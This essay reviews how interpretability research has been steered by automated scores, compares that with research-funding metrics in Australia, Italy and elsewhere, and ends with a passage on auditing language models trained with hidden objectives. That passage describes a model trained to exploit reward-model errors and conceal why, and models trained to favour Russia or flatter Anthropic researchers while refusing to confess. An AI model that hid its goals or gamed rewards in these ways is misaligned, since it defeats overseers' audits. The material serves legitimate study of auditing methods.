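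This is the most direct evidence that a score influenced the choice of research. It comes from a researcher who took part in that choice, and it reflects poorly on their own papers. But the researcher gave this account more than a year later, while arguing for a different approach. We also can't know how the team would have done if it had used practical tasks from the start. In early 2024 it might have picked poor tasks, or found that its SAEs were not yet good enough for it to learn anything from the tasks.

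Other statements support the same conclusion, but they aren't independent. Karvonen and colleagues wrote in SAEBench that most new designs were "guided by optimizing the sparsity-fidelity tradeoff", and that many researchers defaulted to it because existing evaluations were so narrow. Nanda and Chanin both co-wrote that paper. Chanin's later audit describes how a poor metric could misdirect a whole field. Each paper makes a small change and defends it with a score, and the next paper builds on whichever version scored best. If the score is unreliable, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

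Chanin didn't trace this process through actual papers, but did measure how closely the metrics agree, which the process depends on. Their rankings of four deliberately different SAEs were broadly similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For four versions of one design, the average was only 0.08. Most papers compare small variations, so which SAE wins depends heavily on the metric. If the field had settled on a different metric in 2024, it might well have built on different SAEs.

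### Did the competition produce worse SAEs?

The DeepMind team's complaint is about lost time, a weaker claim than saying the competition made SAEs worse. The SAEBench results suggest it made them somewhat better. Every newer design Karvonen and colleagues tested beat the 2023 design on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Chanin has since given good reasons to distrust SCR and TPP, but the main RAVEL score held up well in the same audit. The 2023 design was still the best at representing a concept in a single feature when more than 200 features were active.

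Matryoshka SAEs performed best on most SAEBench metrics but ranked fifth of seven on reconstruction when fewer than 100 features were active. They are the best available example of a good idea that competition on reconstruction scores could have kept from being published, but they were published in December 2024, three months before SAEBench appeared.

None of this shows a Goodhart effect in the strict sense. Showing one would require comparing how well reconstruction predicted usefulness before and after the competition.

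### How common is scoring by machine?

van der Ben and colleagues surveyed how researchers evaluate SAEs and concluded that tests of interpretability rely "predominantly" on automated scores. This seems to conflict with SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues say that reconstruction has dominated. The two claims are about different things. Designers led with reconstruction, and when they also wanted to know whether people could understand the features, they mostly used an automated score. But neither paper counted how many studies used which measure, so "predominantly" and "most" are the judgements of well-informed readers.

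The survey also gives a reason to doubt that explanation scores have pushed designs in one direction. It cites a study in which larger dictionaries got lower explanation scores, whereas Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose with dictionary size. A team that chose its dictionary size by score could have picked a larger or smaller dictionary, depending on its scoring pipeline.

For *ExCritique*, published in November 2026, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations that models write. All nine said automated judges and metrics were becoming more popular. The five who worked at large technology companies said automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text, because they needed results quickly and could seldom wait for human ratings. Academics were more willing to collect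 human ratings. One professor typically has people rate a small subset and compares their ratings with the automated scores.

Nine people are too few to estimate how common a practice is, and three of them had never evaluated explanations directly. Hossain and colleagues were also designing a tool for explanations of answers about images, which differ from feature labels. The interviews show that people can rely on a score without trusting it much. One participant said the most important problem was "making sense of the score", and another trusted a score when it agreed with their own judgement. Nobody described starting or abandoning a project because of a score.

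### Saliency maps and highlighted words

Saliency maps, an older explanation method, colour the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested them by replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once. If a map explains what the classifier has learned, it should change when the weights do.

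Their simplest example is a model with two inputs, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input, is $(w_1,w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. Another popular method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives $(w_1x_1,w_2x_2)$. If black pixels have the value 0, their entries are 0 whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bird on a black background still appears in the explanation when the model's weights are random.

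The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes the results on real networks. Plain gradient maps changed a great deal, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM were "essentially edge detectors" that traced the outlines of objects and depended little on what the classifier had learned. One such method looked ground-breaking when it came out, according to the textbook.

The maps impressed people by how they looked, so this isn't an early case of a field misled by its metrics. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar start for methods that highlight the important words in a text. Researchers looked at selected examples and checked whether the highlighted words matched their intuition. They introduced numerical scores partly to replace that habit. The history of saliency maps is therefore a warning about judging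 explanations by eye when there is no good score, as well as about explanations that barely depend on the model.

The new scores had their own weakness. Two standard ones delete words from a text $x$ and watch the classifier's confidence $f$ in its original verdict. If $e$ stands for the highlighted words,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }e),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(e)-f(x)$$

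Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. A higher score is better because it suggests that the highlighted words mattered.

Texts with missing words look odd, and Hsia and colleagues exploited this by adding a detector that recognizes whether a text is whole, contains only the highlighted words, or is missing them. Whole texts still go to the original classifier. When the highlighted words are missing, the system reports a confidence of 0 in the original verdict, which raises the score in the example from 0.3 to 0.7.

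On a set of film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness score of one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89, while verdicts and highlighted words on ordinary texts stayed the same. Even the score for words highlighted at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65. Without the trick, the best genuine method in the comparison scored only 0.38.

This shows that someone could deliberately inflate the scores. Hsia and colleagues don't report that anyone had done so to win a comparison, and it would be hard to do by accident because it takes a purpose-built detector. But a milder version could arise in training if an explainer and scorer learned to use giveaways such as the surplus marks in Neuronpedia's fuzzing items.

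### Scores that people don't agree with

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered a model's decision, for example that a mushroom would have counted as edible if it hadn't smelled of fish. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026) compared seven standard metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 such explanations. Only one metric, which measures how clearly the altered case belongs to its new category, correlated significantly with overall ratings. Its correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size.

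The near-zero averages partly hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity levels, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there were none. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. But their questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4. Unless they reversed this before the analysis, which they don't mention, the correlations imply the opposite preferences. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

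With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. The raters were members of the public who judged whether an explanation seemed satisfying, and a satisfying explanation may not be useful. Still, researchers routinely use these metrics to compare methods, and the study gives little reason to think that people prefer the explanations that score best. It measured the correlations only once, so it doesn't show whether they were ever stronger.

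### What cheap scores made possible

The same history supports a more favourable reading, in which researchers used these scores because nothing better took as little time and effort, and then used them to help find the scores' own faults. The JumpReLU study collected 405 human ratings, while its automated test covered 154,000 features, 1,000 for each of 154 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues could compare more than 200 SAEs only because they required each full evaluation to finish within one or two hours. That comparison showed that reconstruction was a poor guide to the other metrics. The experiments with random models and random directions also needed automated scores, because they tested whether those scores would fall.

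Saying there was "nothing better" is somewhat generous. In the Gated study, the raters' answers favoured the new design by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). I estimate from the width of that interval that rating about 800 features, instead of 342, would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A large laboratory could have run a study of that size once. But architecture research consists mostly of trying variants, and the laboratory could hardly have run such a study for each one.

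In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed another test, which compares SAEs with a dictionary built by hand for a particular task. According to van der Ben and colleagues, its results are hard to compare across settings because somebody must first decide which variables matter for the task. Reconstruction needs no such decision. It also separates similar SAEs more clearly than any other metric in Chanin's audit, which makes it attractive to researchers who want a definite result quickly. Van der Ben and colleagues want to keep automated explanation scores, which they consider the most scalable way to interpret individual features.

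### How to find out whether scores caused the choices

Somebody could start by going through every SAE paper since 2023 and recording which metric its abstract leads with and whether later work adopted its design. This would replace "most" with a number, but it wouldn't show that the scores caused the adoption, since a design may score well and be adopted simply because it is good.

The noise in the scores offers a way around this. When two SAEs are about equally good, luck largely decides which one scores higher. On TPP with 50 deletions, for instance, any lead smaller than 0.083 could easily be chance. If $m$ is an SAE's lead over its closest rival, the effect of coming first is

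$$\tau=\lim_{m\downarrow 0}\mathbb{E}[\text{adoption}\mid m]-\lim_{m\uparrow 0}\mathbb{E}[\text{adoption}\mid m]$$

where adoption could be downloads or follow-up papers. Narrow winners and narrow losers should be of similar quality on average. If researchers nevertheless download the winners much more often, the ranking itself is influencing them. The SAEBench collection would be a natural place to try this, because it publishes scores for many SAEs that differ only slightly. For whole designs the method would probably fail, since SAEBench covers only seven and authors rarely publish the ones that lost.

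Those unpublished designs matter most in judging whether scores have misdirected research. If a score has led teams to abandon good ideas, the evidence is in laboratories' experiment logs, which would show what teams dropped and which result they had seen just before. A laboratory could also test a sample of its discarded SAEs on practical tasks. If they did as well as the ones it kept, selecting by score had not improved performance on those tasks.

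## What happened when research itself was scored by numbers?

Interpretability researchers have competed on automated scores for only a few years, and much of the evidence about how the scores affected their choices is in private experiment logs. Governments and universities have scored scientists by numbers for decades. They changed the rules on known dates and the resulting papers are public, so effects are easier to look for there.

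### The impact factor and the h-index

The journal impact factor is a journal's average number of recent citations per paper. For 2025 it is

$$\text{IF}_{2025}=\frac{\text{citations in 2025 to papers from 2023 and 2024}}{\text{papers published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

If a journal published 100 papers over 2023 and 2024, and those papers drew 300 citations in 2025, its impact factor for 2025 is 3. If one paper drew 201 of those citations, the other 99 papers averaged one each. The impact factor is therefore a poor guide to any particular paper in the journal.

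The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch defined in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005), scores an individual researcher. It is the largest number $h$ such that the researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. A researcher whose papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has $h=4$, because four of the papers have at least 4 citations but only three have at least 5.

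Hirsch preferred $h$ to the total number of citations, which a few highly cited papers can inflate and which favours review articles. If the author's most-cited paper had 1,000 citations, $h$ would still be 4. But authors can easily raise $h$ by citing their own papers that are just short of the threshold. This author needs one more citation for the fourth paper and two for the fifth to reach $h=5$, and can supply all three by citing both papers in the next article and the fifth again in the one after.

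People soon applied the h-index beyond individuals. *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis* mentions its use for journals, research projects and research groups, and *Introducing the H-Index in Telescope Statistics* extends it to observatories. The first paper also reports that the h-index correlates positively with experts' evaluations of research, so it had some basis as a measure of quality to start with.

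Scoring research by numbers saves evaluators a lot of reading. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, argues that evaluators turned to numbers partly because senior researchers can review only so much work before their own research suffers. Finland tied part of its funding for university hospitals to publications weighted by journal impact factor. Spain began paying salary bonuses in 1989 for articles in prestigious journals, mainly those in roughly the top third of their field.

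Hiring is harder to document because committees seldom record how they weigh a candidate's papers. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization, had 12.5 publications on average in 2005 and 22 in 2013. The increase is consistent with committees rewarding long publication lists, but papers also have more authors than they used to, which lengthens everyone's list.

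### Paying Australian universities by the paper

The Australian government began collecting universities' publication counts in 1993 and added them to a research funding formula in 1995. A refereed article earned the same amount wherever it appeared. In 2002, publications determined 10% of three funding schemes, worth 271.3, 102.0 and 515.6 million Australian dollars, and universities reported 26,877 publication units. Each unit was therefore worth

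$$\frac{0.10\times(271.3+102.0+515.6)\text{ million}}{26{,}877}\approx 3{,}307\text{ dollars}$$

A book counted as five units. The sums had been much smaller at first. In 1996, each unit earned a university 761 dollars, and publication counts determined about 0.6% of universities' block operating grants.

*Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index had grown by 25% in a decade, while its rank for citation impact among eleven countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. In a 2004 chapter, Butler examined where the extra papers had been published. Butler sorted the index's journals into quarters by average citations per paper and tracked Australian universities' share of the papers in each quarter.

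| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organization CSIRO had no such formula and showed no turning point around 1989–93. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. The pattern held in most fields, although physicists increased their share of the most cited journals by 42%. Individual universities varied more. Of the 24 that grew faster in the second period, 15 grew most in the least cited quarter.

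van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's main conclusions. They found that Australia had improved both its share of publications and their quality, and that if the funding affected quality at all, the effect was positive. Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, summarizes the exchange that followed. Critics thought Butler had measured too early to see the effect of the policy. Butler answered that universities had known about the changes and reacted before they took effect. Butler also pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals, just not at the rate at which they increased their output in low-impact ones.

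Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate total from average impact. Suppose a university publishes 100 papers in top journals, with 10 citations each, and 100 in weak journals, with 1 each. It then increases the first group by 28% and the second by 100%, as in Butler's table. Total citations rise from 1,100 to 1,480, but the average per paper falls from 5.5 to

$$\frac{128\times 10+200\times 1}{328}\approx 4.5$$

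So a large rise in total impact doesn't refute Butler. But Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018) report in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior* that van den Besselaar and colleagues also found a rise in impact per publication, which does conflict with Butler.

The dates are a problem for Butler's case. Australia's fall from sixth to tenth place was complete by 1993, two years before publication counts entered the formula. Anticipation could explain a change shortly before a policy, but is unlikely to explain one that began around 1988. In a 2003 paper, Butler blamed a wider "culture of evaluation", which has no clear starting date. The shift toward less cited journals fits the policy better, and the comparison with hospitals and agencies makes that link more convincing. But the shift shows where the extra papers appeared, not how good they were, since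 some papers in weak journals are good.

Universities very likely published more because each paper earned money, but the effect on average quality remains disputed. Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, quotes the two sides' opposite conclusions and asks how they could come from the same country's data. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, explains that such questions are hard to settle because other things change at the same time as the policy, and because it must also be shown how a national rule reached the individual researchers whose papers make up the national figures. Abramo and colleagues support part of that link by citing a study which found that Australian universities overwhelmingly copied the national indicators into their internal rules.

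In 1999 a ministerial paper proposed dropping publication counts from the funding formula because they had probably raised volume "at the expense of quality". The body representing the universities objected, and the government kept the counts. Publications had a 10% weight in the formula, but more than half of the universities were getting more than 10% of their money through them, and one got over 40%. Central Queensland University, however, said that collecting and checking the counts cost more than they brought in.

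Norway tried a different formula in the mid-2000s that gave more points for publishing in a higher tier of outlets. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) compared the two countries and found that in Norway, output rose, citation impact stayed level and researchers did not move to the lowest-impact journals. This suggests that a better-designed count does less harm. However, *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) argues that the comparison's evidence contradicts its conclusion. The two countries also changed their rules a decade apart, so their results could differ for many other reasons.

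### Self-citation in Italy

Since a reform in 2010, researchers in Italy have needed a national qualification before they can apply for a professorship. In the sciences, candidates must pass thresholds on two of three indicators: number of articles, number of citations and h-index. At first, each threshold was the median among professors who already held the rank the candidate sought. Researchers' citations of their own work counted in full.

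Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in the citations of the whole country. Researchers can inflate their numbers by citing themselves or by trading citations in a "citation club", whose members would not show up in a check for individual self-citation. In both cases most of the extra citations stay within Italy. Baccini and colleagues therefore measured what they call inwardness:

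$$I=\frac{\text{citations from papers with an author in the same country}}{\text{all citations}}\times 100$$

They calculated it for the papers that eleven countries published each year from 2000 to 2016. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% to 30.7%, which moved it from sixth place to second, behind only the United States. Until 2008 it had grown in step with the others. We can compare how much growth accelerated after 2008 in Italy and in the other ten countries, whose inwardness grew by 1.18 points on average in the first period and 3.55 in the second:

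$$(8.29-1.82)-(3.55-1.18)\approx 4.1\text{ percentage points}$$

Roughly 4 of every 100 citations to recent Italian papers are domestic citations that the general trend doesn't explain. Sweden and Switzerland have identical figures in every column of the published data, which looks like a copying error, but an error in one country's data out of ten could hardly produce a gap this large.

The acceleration starts around 2010, slightly before the new rules. This is less damaging than the equivalent problem in Australia, because inwardness is counted by the year of the cited paper. If somebody cites a 2009 paper in 2012 to pass a threshold, the figure for 2009 goes up. International collaboration doesn't seem to explain the acceleration either. A rise in collaboration would be an innocent explanation, since a paper by Italian and French authors picks up domestic citations from both countries,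 but Italy had no unusual increase and ended the period with the least collaboration of any European country in the comparison.

Baccini and colleagues did not observe any citation clubs, but infer gaming by ruling out other explanations. They admit they have no direct evidence against one of these, that Italians narrowed their research to topics that mostly Italians study. They consider it implausible because Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields, and all those fields would have had to narrow at once. They also cite a study of four research areas in Italy, which found that self-citation increased significantly among scientists who still needed to pass the thresholds. This evidence about individual scientists, which the Australian debate lacks, makes gaming the most likely explanation for at least a good part of the rise.

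Abramo and colleagues looked for another kind of gaming in Italy. A separate national assessment expected up to three publications from each professor and penalized universities for each missing one. Universities therefore had a reason to get productive staff to add unproductive colleagues' names to papers. They followed professors who published nothing from 2004 to 2010 but published between 2012 and 2016. At some universities, an unusually large share of these professors' papers had only co-authors from the same university. This is consistent with gift authorship, but also with colleagues helping each other restart their research.

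From 2012 onward, Indonesia's national promotion guidelines encouraged internationally indexed publications without distinguishing journal articles from conference papers, which are usually quicker to publish. Academics responded by shifting toward conference papers, and Purnell found that this shift was much larger in Indonesia than in neighbouring countries.

China's universities paid authors directly for papers. By the mid-2010s, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author more than 40,000 US dollars on average, and payments for other journals often depended on the impact factor. In 2020 the government told universities to stop paying cash for papers. China's output had grown enormously by then, but so had its research budget and its number of scientists, so the totals don't show how much of the growth the bonuses caused.

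### How poor methods can spread without cheating

In all of these cases, people knew the rules and could adapt to them. Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to test whether research can deteriorate even if every scientist is honest and nobody reacts to incentives.

It contains 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power $W$, the chance that it detects an effect that really exists, and an effort $e$ between 1 and 100. Its false-positive rate, the chance that it finds an effect where there is none, is

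$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)\,e}$$

In the model, more effort $e$ means fewer false positives but slower work, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in a given time step is $1-0.2\log_{10}e$. Journals accept every new positive result and no new negative ones. Power is fixed at 0.8.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
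|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.67 | 68.0 | 88% |

For example, a laboratory with effort 75 gets a positive result in $0.1\times 0.8+0.9\times 0.05=12.5\%$ of its studies. A laboratory with effort 15 gets a positive result in 26% of its studies and also completes more studies, so it publishes about two and a half times as many papers.

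After each time step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The one with the most credit among another random ten founds a new laboratory, which inherits its founder's methods with occasional small random changes. Careless laboratories publish more, so more new laboratories inherit their methods. Over a million time steps effort collapses, even though no laboratory ever decides to be careless.

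Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, with a penalty for a failed replication equal to the credit from 100 new results. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell nearly to its minimum, though more slowly. With enough replication, careful laboratories could do better on average than careless ones. However, the most successful laboratories were careless ones that had avoided failed replications by luck, and other laboratories copied them. A team that keeps the highest-scoring of ten equally good SAEs has the same problem, because picking from the top of a ranking favours whatever produces extreme scores.

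*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent rebuild of the model that uncovered a programming error. The original program had ignored changes in each laboratory's tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, nearly all studies became replications after about 730,000 time steps, because journals in the model accept every replication. The replications were careless, however, and laboratories later went back to careless new research. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction, and their conclusion stands.

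The model shows that selection alone is enough to make research methods decline, but not that this happened in real science. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24% and didn't improve over those five decades, although statisticians complained about it throughout. This fits a system that doesn't reward careful methods. It doesn't show the decline that the model predicts, though that decline could have ended by 1960.

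The result also depends on what earns credit. If journals published negative results and evaluators valued them as much as positive ones, the laboratory with effort 15 would have only its speed advantage. It would publish 1.2 times as many papers as the laboratory with effort 75, instead of 2.5 times as many. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, a 2019 extension of the model, examines how common or prestigious negative results would have to be. It points to registered reports, where a journal accepts a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Such papers contain far more negative findings than the general literature.

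### DORA, Leiden, the Metric Tide and CoARA

The best-known responses ask evaluators to rely less on numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, opposes using journal measures such as the impact factor to judge individual articles or scientists. A journal's average can depend on a single highly cited paper, so it may reveal little about the journal's other articles.

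The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, accepts numbers but sets out ten principles for their use. Evaluators should use numbers to support expert judgement, fit them to the mission of the institution or researcher, and protect locally relevant research. They should keep their data and methods open and simple, let the people they evaluate check both, and allow for differences between fields. They should also judge individuals by reading a portfolio of their work, avoid false precision, recognize that indicators change behaviour, and revise the indicators regularly.

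Also in 2015, the Metric Tide review in the United Kingdom compared 15 metrics with peer review, using the grades that expert panels had just given nearly 150,000 outputs in a national research assessment. It concluded that no metric could replace the panels, because the results would have been significantly different. This kind of comparison assumes the panels' grades are correct, but when the metrics and the panels disagree, either could be wrong.

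The most recent of the four is the 2022 agreement behind the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA). Its signatories commit to assessing research mainly by qualitative judgement, centred on peer review, and to giving up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index.

Baccini and colleagues doubt that responsible use of indicators is enough to prevent gaming. The Leiden Manifesto recommends a "suite of indicators" to make gaming harder, but gaming apparently spread in Italy even though its system has three. They also point out that candidates who met the thresholds still had to be judged by a committee of experts, so combining numbers with judgement did not prevent gaming either. The first point is weaker, because Italian candidates need to pass only two of the three thresholds, and citing themselves raises both their citation count and their h-index. A suite makes gaming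 harder only if no single tactic can raise enough of its indicators.

Peer review has weaknesses of its own. Smaldino and McElreath note that false positives are notoriously hard for reviewers to spot. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS had two separate committees judge about a tenth of its submissions, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the conference's rate of a little under a quarter, would have disagreed on about 35%, so by that standard luck played a large part in the decisions.

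Researchers and universities also adapt to expert panels. Purnell cites a study of the British assessments, in which panels graded the work that universities submitted. Journal articles rose from 57% of submissions in 2001 to 77% in 2014, while the shares of books, reports and conference papers all fell.

An institution can sign an agreement while its hiring committees keep counting papers. A fairer test would repeat the CNRS count for scientists hired before and after their employer signed, to see whether long publication lists still predict who gets the job.

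### From research metrics to explanation scores

Explanation scores became popular for the same reason as the impact factor: both replace reading that nobody has time to do. People have also used both for things they don't measure well. The impact factor is an average over a journal's papers, but hiring committees use it to judge single papers. Detection scores can likewise be reliable as an average over a dictionary but not for single features, so it is the same mistake to trust a particular label because its dictionary has a high average.

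Selection could also favor easy tests in interpretability without anyone intending it. Suppose two teams have equally good explainers, but one tests its labels against random texts and the other against near misses. Both report their results honestly, but the first team gets higher scores because its test is easier. More people will then probably adopt its code, including the easy test. Nobody has shown that explanation scoring developed this way. Researchers could check whether papers with easier tests attract more users than papers with equally good methods and harder tests.

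The Italian indicators are a warning for benchmarks with many scores. Several of the scores in Chanin's audit measure reconstruction, so one improvement could make an SAE look better on all of those scores.

The incentives are much weaker in interpretability. No government pays laboratories for each label they produce, and few careers formally depend on an explanation score, though good scores help papers get accepted. This is a reason to expect slower and smaller distortions than in Italy, where a researcher without the right numbers could not become a professor. But even small incentives may still distort research. If Butler is right, Australian universities changed what they published when well under 1% of their operating grants was at stake. Training an explainer directly on its score also creates more pressure to raise that score than any scientist faces.

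Explanations are also far easier to retest than psychological studies. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated, and they thought that only repeated replication of every published study would stop careless laboratories from escaping notice. They called this ideal but implausible. Repeated testing of every explanation is affordable if the developers release the model and the dictionary. The model doesn't change between tests, and at Paulo and colleagues' prices, scoring a label again by detection costs less than a cent. Retesting on new random texts would expose a label that had scored well by luck, but not one that is too broad, like "animals".

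## Do explanations help an overseer find problems?

One way to find out whether the label "animals" is too broad is to have someone use it in a task. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by how closely they resemble a real task. In application-grounded tests, experts do the actual task with the help of an explanation, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded tests give ordinary people a simplified task, such as reading an explanation and predicting the model's output. Functionally grounded tests involve no people and use a formal proxy for quality, such as how few parts a model has.

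Simulation, detection and fuzzing are functionally grounded tests, meaning they measure a proxy for explanation quality without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, and they left open which proxies suit which real tasks. To validate explanation scores, researchers have mostly asked people whether a label fits a text, which is very different from an overseer's work.

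Since 2025, several groups have tested interpretability tools on tasks much closer to that work. The investigators in these tests are usually language models, and the 2017 scheme doesn't account for nearly real tasks that no person carries out.

### A model with a hidden motive

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game in which four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that a separate group had given a hidden objective. That group invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high grades to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku that reward models make these errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it never to admit why it did so. Haiku then exploited the other five without being trained to, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well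 as 47 separate habits.

The teams had to explain why the model behaved oddly and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the training data. This suggests that access helped, but the evidence is weak because, if access made no difference, a single failure would still fall on that team one time in four. The successful teams' methods also support this conclusion, since their breakthrough came when they found the few training documents that describe the errors.

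One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI that might have concerning behaviours and looked through the SAE features that became active. One feature responded to training documents about reward-model errors. A semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, later found these documents equally well from the same sentence, though the SAE method had at first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

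The SAE did better when an auditor had only a symptom to work from, such as a model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for that recipe finds other recipes. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe concern reward-model errors, and the researchers confirmed, by switching these features on and off, that they help cause the model to add chocolate.

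People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced the teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and read SAE features. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

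Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. This limits what SAEs add to an audit, because an overseer needs the incriminating documents to train an SAE that works, and an overseer who already has those documents can often find them by ordinary search.

### The same game without the training data

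NLAs, which learn to turn an activation into text and back, helped in the harder situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same target model to a new agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and trained an NLA and an SAE for the target model using only generic data. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that couldn't search any training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. SAEs didn't reliably raise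 the win rate in any version of the test.

The advantage of NLAs depended on what else the agent could use. An NLA still helped when the agent could search all of the training data, but when the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately and the NLA made no difference. Agents with only the pretraining data even did better than agents with all of the training data, because agents with all of it spent most of their time searching data from later stages of training. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found.

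The NLA's verbalizer, the model that writes the explanations, began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned about the reward-model errors. The SAE had no such advantage. The verbalizer may have recalled some of what it knew instead of finding it in the activation. An auditor who wants a lead may not care, but the possibility of recall makes the NLA's wins over the SAE weaker evidence that the explanations describe what the activation contains.

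The choice of layer mattered too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. In a real audit, an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. Even with a well-chosen layer, at least 85% of the attempts without training data failed.

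### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single target can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that rewards evasive answers or a stricter one that also penalizes confessions. This gives $14\times 2\times 2=56$ models.

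The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. It investigated every target 16 times in each configuration. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

Sheshadri and colleagues announced in March 2026 that the agent succeeded about 37% of the time through conversation alone and more than 50% of the time with the best tools. They later found that about 11% of the training examples for the stricter method were faulty, so they retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The main result held, and the table shows some of the corrected figures.

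| Extra tool | Does it use the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

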